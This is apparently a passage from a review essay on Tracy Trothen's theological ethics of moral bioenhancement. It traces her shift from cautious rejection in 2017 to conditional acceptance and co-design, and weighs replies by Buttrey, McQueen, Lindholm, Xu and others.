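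Trothen says such a treatment could be therapeutic and desirable if Hughes is right. She does not believe anyone has a single fixed identity, and she points out that education changes people too. But she remains "uneasy", because societies tend to judge unusual brains by current norms. It is unclear who should decide which differences are limitations and which are lucky accidents.

Her worry is most serious when a doctor or a court makes that decision. A man who is ashamed of his violent temper and asks for help has decided for himself. Everyone learns shame from other people, so if Trothen objected that he did too, that would be little reason to refuse him.

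### Does starting from community settle the question of compulsion?

Trothen contributes to the debate about choice mainly by denying that choices are private. Even making breakfast depends on farmers, drivers and shop workers, and on the families, media and health officials who shape people's idea of what breakfast is. She calls an individualistic notion of moral enhancement an "oxymoron". She says the discussion should start with the well-being of all life and give primary attention to the most marginalised.

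This is a good answer to anyone who says that enhancement is nobody else's business, but it does not settle whether a government may force someone to take a drug. The case for compulsory vaccination also starts from the harm that one person's refusal can do to others. If a safe drug made powerful people less cruel to those below them, Trothen's premises might even support compelling them to take it.

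She does have some grounds for resisting. She says that moral bioenhancement should preserve some continuity with a person's life story and help that person become who they want to be. An unwilling adult could refuse on that basis. But she also says that global well-being is important, and she does not say which should prevail when the two conflict.

Her condition also protects children least. A two-year-old has little life story to continue and no settled idea of who they want to become. Small children are also those Persson and Savulescu most want to reach. Trothen writes of having to "convince" people to accept a treatment, which suggests that she prefers persuasion, but she never rules out compulsion. Mercer and Trothen also leave the question open.

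### Who has to change

Trothen's best example is an elderly person with dementia who behaves violently. A drug to reduce the aggression may not work if dementia is causing it. She asks whether it might be more therapeutic to give care home staff and managers something to increase their empathy and compassion.

The question is useful because it shows that the obvious response assumes the fault lies in the resident, who is the least powerful person in the building and may be unable to consent. He might hit out because he is in pain, or because a stranger is undressing him in a hurry, and a more empathetic carer might notice this. Staff can also refuse a drug more easily than he can, although their employer could pressure them.

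It is less convincing as a proposal. Suppose a care worker has two hours to wash and dress eight residents, or 15 minutes each, and the violent resident stays calm only if the worker takes 30. A drug makes the worker more compassionate, so she gives that resident the half hour, which leaves less than 13 minutes for each of the other seven. Making this worker more compassionate does not give the home the second worker it needs.

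Trothen also groups staff with managers, although her own argument gives a reason to separate them. Care workers often have low pay and little authority, and by her account such people may need more assertiveness, not more empathy. A manager who sets the rota is a better candidate for increased empathy, but even a very compassionate manager has to work within a budget.

In *Too good for this world*, Katherine Ward (2024) adapts the idea of a "misfit" from disability studies, where it describes a poor match between a person and the surrounding world. A morally enhanced person, such as the care worker, might feel strongly called to do something impossible. Ward argues that this could cause extreme moral disempowerment and moral injury, which is already prevalent among health workers and soldiers returning from war. She concludes that any safety framework for moral bioenhancement should take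 this into account.

Trothen and Ward both look at the fit between a person and a situation, but Trothen fears that a treatment will strengthen the wrong trait, while Ward's objection applies even if it strengthens the right one. Zohny (2018), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, discusses the related case of a treatment that improves someone's motives but lowers their well-being. He argues that if enhancement means a change that tends to improve a person's well-being, such a treatment would count as a disability.

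Persson and Savulescu could reply that misfits are a problem mainly while few people are enhanced. One person who feels how serious climate change is can do little about it, but a majority could vote for a carbon tax. If so, Ward's objection is stronger against voluntary enhancement of a few people than against compulsory, widespread enhancement. But it still applies in the care home unless the people who fund the home change too.

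### Efficiency and the use of resources

Trothen thinks technology encourages people to value utility and efficiency. The more dishwashers, food processors and specialty toasters they own, the faster they expect household tasks to be done, and they come to expect the same speed in work and sport. Eventually they discard anything, or anyone, that does not fit. In the care home, valuing efficiency would favour sedating the resident, since a quiet resident takes up less staff time.

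She says that Herbert Marcuse, Jürgen Habermas and Michel Foucault have argued this persuasively about enhancement technologies, "including moral bioenhancements". They can hardly have discussed moral bioenhancement, because the works she cites date from 1964 to 1988 and the modern debate about it began two decades later. She is applying their criticism of technology to a new case, and it fits only partly. The altruism that Persson and Savulescu want would lead rich people to pay higher taxes and consume less, which is not obviously efficient from the point of view of the rich. The criticism works better against the hope that a pill could replace slow and expensive moral education. Trothen fears that this hope could reduce support for research on teaching empathy, but Persson and Savulescu want more moral education alongside any drug.

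She also asks whether pursuing moral bioenhancement is a just use of resources, but she gives no costs and does not compare it with any particular alternative. Persson and Savulescu see no reason why the research should be especially expensive, though they call the task of treating perhaps hundreds of millions of people "daunting".

They worry more about who would be in charge. They describe a "bootstrapping problem", in which morally imperfect people would have to use the means of moral improvement wisely. This is close to Trothen's question about who decides which virtues to promote, but they worry about human failings in general, while she asks which people will hold the power and whether the marginalised will have a say. Her version is more practical because a government could address it by changing who makes the decisions.

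### The verdicts of 2017

In the article, Trothen judges moral bioenhancement "unwarranted" for now. The most likely exception is Hughes's case of people with neurological barriers. She adds that safe enhancements suited to the well-being of the marginalised could become "very desirable", provided people combine them with education, self-examination and an appreciation of interdependence. This is compatible with the "cautious justification" she allows in her book chapter, but the article starts from a refusal and the chapter sounds more open.

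Neither verdict is a religious prohibition. A secular reader could accept the article's reasons, which are that the science is at an early stage and that there are doubts about what the virtues mean and who needs which ones. The care-home example doesn't rely on theology, and the same reader could agree that lives are interdependent and replace the preferential option for the poor with a secular theory of justice that gives priority to the worst off.

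The doctrine matters more for two other claims. Trothen regards vulnerability as a virtue, while a secular reader may regard it as a misfortune that medicine should reduce. She also holds that every person has a dignity that does not depend on usefulness or reason. Many secular people believe this too, but philosophers who tie moral standing to mental capacities would want an argument for it. Swinton can say that God remembers a woman with advanced dementia and no visitors. Interdependence alone is a weaker reason to value her, because hardly anyone depends on her any more.

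## Conditional acceptance and other Christian views, 2021 to 2026

Trothen called moral bioenhancement unwarranted in 2017, but she and Mercer were much more favorable in their 2021 textbook. They write that moral bioenhancements "could be hugely valuable in today's world", provided that people combine them with knowledge of, for example, how social systems advantage some and disadvantage others. They add that giving up because the subject is complicated would mean doing less good than people reasonably could. They want to balance caution against reasonable risk, without making the vulnerable bear most of that risk.

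The 2022 article is more guarded. In her own part of it, Trothen thinks moral bioenhancements could fit some liberal forms of Christianity, provided they are safe, serve social justice and only supplement other kinds of moral formation. She also wants them tailored to individuals and their social contexts. The three authors jointly conclude that hasty use would be unethical. Once their concerns are answered more fully, they say, such treatments may be theologically justifiable as a supplement.

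### How far Trothen changed her mind

Trothen's position changed more in emphasis than in substance. In her 2017 article she already accepted that safe enhancements might be justified under similar conditions, and her book chapter of that year was more open. The position she took in 2022 differs mainly in that she accepts enhancement with conditions, rather than rejecting it with exceptions as she did in the 2017 article. The practical result is the same for now, since she also says in 2022 that there is no consensus on whether any of these treatments would work as a moral enhancer.

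The warmest wording appears in the textbook, but it is also the hardest to attribute to Trothen because she wrote the book with Mercer. In a 2024 review for Reading Religion, Melanie Dzugan called the book's tone "technologically optimistic" and thought it a corrective for readers inclined to see enhancement as exaggerated or evil. A year after the textbook, in a section she wrote alone, Trothen moved from calling such treatments potentially "hugely valuable" to calling them, more cautiously, compatible with some liberal forms of Christianity. This change suggests that she was not moving steadily towards acceptance.

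Trothen's position does seem to have shifted in one respect. In 2017 she treated education mainly as an alternative to drugs, but by 2022 she treated it as something a drug might supplement. She also discusses the theologian Philip Hefner, who calls people "created co-creators" with a duty to work to improve life. His view gives Christians a reason to develop new treatments, though Trothen acknowledges that critics find him too trusting of human goodness.

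Both later texts also illustrate Persson and Savulescu's fear with small drones that use facial recognition to choose whom to kill. The example supports Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis better than their remedy, because armies and arms companies would build such weapons, and making ordinary citizens more altruistic would affect those organisations only indirectly.

### Co-design

Trothen's most practical new proposal is co-design, which means including people from diverse and marginalised groups when a technology is created. She connects it with the Christian teaching that the last shall be first. She also claims that people on the margins are needed to show what is wrong with a society and how to put it right.

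Trothen treats artificial intelligence as a warning for moral bioenhancement. Mercer and Trothen say that few of the programmers at leading technology companies are people of colour, and that AI partly informed by racialised attitudes will amplify them. Trothen adds that facial recognition software often reflects its coders' biases. A privileged team designing a moral enhancer could likewise build its own idea of a good person into the product.

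In 2017 Trothen asked who would decide which virtues to promote, and co-design begins to answer that question. If everyone on the team resembled Ann, who thinks mostly of herself, they might conclude that the whole population needed more altruism. Beth, who wears herself out for other people, could tell them what their drug would do to her before anyone sold it. But Beth has trouble refusing anyone, so she might go along with the rest of the team. She would need real power, perhaps a veto, and Trothen does not say how much power co-designers should have.

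She also does not say how a team should settle disagreements, which are likely if, as she argues, the meaning of compassion varies between communities. Someone with advanced dementia could not join the team, so relatives or carers would have to speak for him, and they have interests of their own. The designers also lose control of the drug once it is on sale. A diverse team might design it for care-home managers, and a manager might then give it to the residents.

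### More than biochemistry

Trothen rejects the idea that moral improvement is purely biochemical. She cites Harris Wiseman, a critic of moral bioenhancement who makes the point more forcefully. Wiseman argues in *Theological Ethics and the Superficiality of Moral Bioenhancement Discourse* that no gene or brain region is responsible for morality. He adds that justice between two people differs from justice between nations or between rich and poor, so a person might need an absurd number of drugs to become just. He would accept a drug only as a limited aid for someone already committed to changing, for example in treating alcoholism.

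This objection does little to weaken the position of Persson and Savulescu, who want moral reasoning alongside any drug. It applies better to some of the others Wiseman criticizes, such as the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried, who by Wiseman's account describes evil as a disease for doctors to diagnose and treat.

Wiseman's biological argument also proves less than he thinks. Alcohol makes some people violent even though no part of the brain is dedicated to drunken violence, and another substance could in principle make them gentler. His point about context is stronger, because gentler people still have to work out what justice requires, and a drug can't do that for them.

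### Empathy training and caring robots

Trothen thinks that education and "empathy labs", which use role-playing and simulation, may be better than drugs or brain stimulation at teaching people to examine themselves. Mercer and Trothen divide empathy into cognitive, affective and behavioural parts. They report that teachers have had most success with the cognitive part, which is understanding that other people may think and feel differently from oneself.

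That is awkward for Trothen, because Persson and Savulescu say psychopaths may be good at imagining other people's states of mind. The man in her own example, who sees that a woman is in pain and exploits her, understands her well enough to do so. Training might make him better at exploiting people. It would help a kind but hurried nurse who mistakes a patient's fear for rudeness much more. Empathy training and a drug that increases sympathetic concern would therefore treat different failings, which is a better reason for combining them than any Trothen gives.

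Her doubt that many people will do the necessary self-critical work counts against education as well as drugs. It also makes the textbook's condition very hard to meet. If moral bioenhancement is valuable only to people who also understand privilege, and few people will come to understand it, then moral bioenhancement will be valuable to few people.

A university could make the work compulsory, as it can for nursing and medical students. Some students would then change their minds, and others would learn to write the reflections their teachers expect. Trothen suggests that enhancers that improve attention might help people examine themselves. Such enhancers might help a student finish the reading, but they would not make him want to apply it to himself.

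Mercer and Trothen themselves say that people already know how to address climate change but lack the political will. More instruction would do little to solve that problem. Michael Buttrey, the Anglican co-author of the 2022 article, discusses a similar case, John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 study of students at Princeton Seminary. Students who were late to give a talk were less willing to stop for someone groaning in an alley, even when the talk was about the Good Samaritan.

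Buttrey replies that the students may have been trying to keep a promise to their professors, and that Aristotle expected virtue to be rare among people with little experience of life. He may be right that the study does not disprove that virtue exists. But he also says that observing behaviour is not enough to detect virtue, which would make it hard to show that education produces it.

Trothen's other alternative is robots. Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics, is used with patients and families at Humber River Hospital in Toronto, and its designers equipped it to detect emotions and respond supportively. Trothen suggests that a robot's caring behaviour may encourage people to behave the same way, but she cites no study that tested this. Comforting patients is useful, but they are unlikely to be the people who most need moral improvement. She accepts that robots cannot entirely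 replace human touch or fully address spiritual distress.

### Buttrey on reliability and freedom

According to Buttrey, Persson and Savulescu claim that moral bioenhancement would produce right action more effectively than education does, without restricting freedom any further. He doubts that it could do both. Education is unreliable largely because people are free to reject what they learn. A treatment that preserved this freedom would presumably meet the same obstacle, and one that overcame it would leave people less free.

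But people also fail for other reasons. Suppose 100 pupils have had the same moral education. Thirty behave well, 40 accept what they learned but care too little to act on it, and 30 reject it. A treatment that helped the 40 act on their convictions would raise the number who behave well from 30 to 70 without overriding anybody. It would be more reliable than education alone and no more restrictive.

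Buttrey's argument still holds for the 30 who reject the teaching. A would-be terrorist is likely to be one of them, so the argument is a serious problem for Persson and Savulescu's 2008 case for compulsory treatment. It matters much less for climate change, where many people already believe they should do more.

Buttrey is also persuasive about genetic engineering. The philosopher Mark Walker proposed a "Genetic Virtue Project" to select or engineer genes that promote virtue, and suggested that children born with the wrong enhancements could go to "remedial camps". Buttrey calls this suggestion chilling. He points out that a pupil can reject a moral education without help, while an engineered person would need willing doctors or geneticists to change the result. A pill is different because an adult can usually stop taking it. Buttrey himself thinks a drug to reduce violent impulses would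 not differ much from existing treatments for depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Buttrey would still regard such a drug as a complement to virtue. Following the philosopher Julia Annas, he describes virtue as an intelligent skill, which people first learn by imitation and may eventually practise better than their teachers. Her account leaves out children and, by implication, people with intellectual disabilities. He therefore turns to Thomas Aquinas, who taught that God gives people faith, hope and charity. Receiving these gifts does not depend on any particular mental capacity. This helps with a difficulty in Trothen's account of the image of God, since someone with advanced dementia may be unable to value interdependence but could still receive these gifts.

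Buttrey and Trothen disagree about self-denial, though neither mentions the disagreement. Buttrey notes that Christians honour martyrs and monks, and doubts that governments or drug companies would fund enhancers that encouraged people to live like them. He worries that Christians who used enhancers might adopt the designers' idea of goodness. Trothen worries that churches have preached self-sacrifice to people who already sacrificed too much. A drug designed to address her concern might discourage the radical generosity he wants to protect.

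### McQueen on knowledge and the will

Moira McQueen, the Roman Catholic co-author, also draws on Aquinas. A moral decision requires knowledge of the facts, but carrying it out requires an act of will, and people sometimes do what they know to be wrong. She accepts that safe treatments to improve cognition could help people make better-informed decisions, but doubts that the treatments would make people good. Given the same facts about a coming famine, one person might send help and another might see a chance to profit.

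McQueen directs this argument at Persson and Savulescu. She says they hope greater cognitive capacity will improve moral decisions and believe everyone will recognise what to do once they have more information about the dangers. This misreads them, because in their 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement they argued that moral enhancement would have to accompany it. Trothen describes their position correctly earlier in the same article.

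McQueen's main point is one of their premises. Lindholm (2021), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Permissible on Luther's View of Sin and Redemption?*, quotes them as calling weakness of will "a problem of motivation". People who believe they should help the global poor may not feel enough sympathy to do it. McQueen's criticism fits Harris better, who relies much more on reasoning and cognitive enhancement.

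She also treats their claim that harming is easier than helping as a claim about human nature, and cites the long history of war and colonisation to support it. But their claim is about opportunity and the fragility of life, and it would hold even if everyone were perfectly good.

A drug that strengthened sympathy would act on motives, so McQueen's argument about knowledge does not apply to it. She could reply that a person may feel sorry for the poor and still choose to keep their money. That would limit the drug's effect without making the drug useless.

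Her other objection comes from Russell Hittinger, who argues that modern technology tends to replace human action, and from Hochschild, who fears that automation will persuade people that they are not moral agents. The objection applies well to the "conscience apps" that Mercer and Trothen expect in the coming decades, because someone who asked an app what to do every time might lose the habit of deciding. It applies less well to a drug, because the person who takes it still has to decide.

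### Lutheran and Reformed alternatives

Stefan Lindholm places Trothen among several theologians who wrote about moral bioenhancement in 2017. Celia Deane-Drummond called it a misguided quick fix, and Todd Daly opposed it because he thinks people cannot grasp the depth of human immorality apart from Christ. Adam Willows defended a modest version as a supplement to virtue, which is close to the view Trothen reached in 2022.

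Lindholm concludes that Martin Luther would probably have rejected moral bioenhancement because it is "not radical enough". Luther held that sin affects the whole person's relationship with God, so that sinners are "curved in" on themselves and turn even good things to selfish ends. Persson and Savulescu think people know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. On Luther's view, this misdiagnoses the problem, because people do not properly know the good either, and cannot see their own condition until God reveals it to them.

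Trothen does not ask whether people are capable of the self-examination she recommends. She thinks education can show people how their social position distorts what they see. A Lutheran could reply that the distortion goes deeper, and that a man might study his privilege carefully and become proud of how well he understood it. Trothen could answer with Saiving's objection that a picture of sin as selfishness does not fit someone like Beth.

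Luther also thought that Christians should expect a daily struggle with sin, and that the absence of any struggle could be a bad sign. He might have worried about a man who took a drug, no longer had to fight his temper, and thought himself cured.

Lindholm's argument would count against nearly all secular attempts at moral improvement, including ordinary schooling. Yet Luther favoured moral exhortation and playful teaching for children. If Lutherans can support schools and laws because these help people live together, they could for the same reason support a drug that reduced violence, without claiming that it removed sin, and Lindholm leaves this possibility open.

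The Reformed tradition, which goes back to John Calvin, offers a more favourable answer. In *Shall we sanctify ourselves with biomedical technology?*, Xu (2024) distinguishes passive sanctification, in which God makes a person holy, from the active sanctification that follows, in which the person seeks to grow morally. Xu argues that moral bioenhancement can belong to active sanctification, as a result of a good work that a sanctified person freely performs in imitation of Christ, provided that God's action keeps its priority.

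Trothen asks what a technology does to relationships and to the marginalised, while Xu asks whose action comes first and whether the person acts freely. Xu's concern with freedom suggests a clearer objection to compulsion than Trothen offers, since an unwilling patient would not be freely performing a good work. But two people could take the same pill, one out of gratitude to God and the other as a substitute for God, and no doctor or regulator could tell them apart. Trothen's conditions are easier for a public body to use, because it can test whether a drug is safe and find out who helped to design it.

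### Trothen's later work

Trothen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a chapter in preparation, "Moral Bioenhancement, Co-design, and Christianity: On Becoming Better", for a collection on the ethics of transhumanism edited by Georg Theiner and Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson. Palgrave Macmillan has since published the collection, which Dunér (2026) reviewed.

The chapter has almost certainly appeared under a new title. Trothen contributed to Theiner, Malapi-Nelson and colleagues' *Technologies of the Future Self*, and the book's thirteenth chapter is "On Becoming Better: Some Ethical Questions from a Feminist Christian Theological Perspective". The new title keeps the first words of the old subtitle but omits moral bioenhancement and co-design.

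Trothen's most recent book, *Understanding Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (Reed and Trothen 2026), covers chatbots, assistive technology for older people, military drones, sport and teaching, among other subjects. None of the chapter titles mentions moral enhancement, though the chapters may still discuss it.
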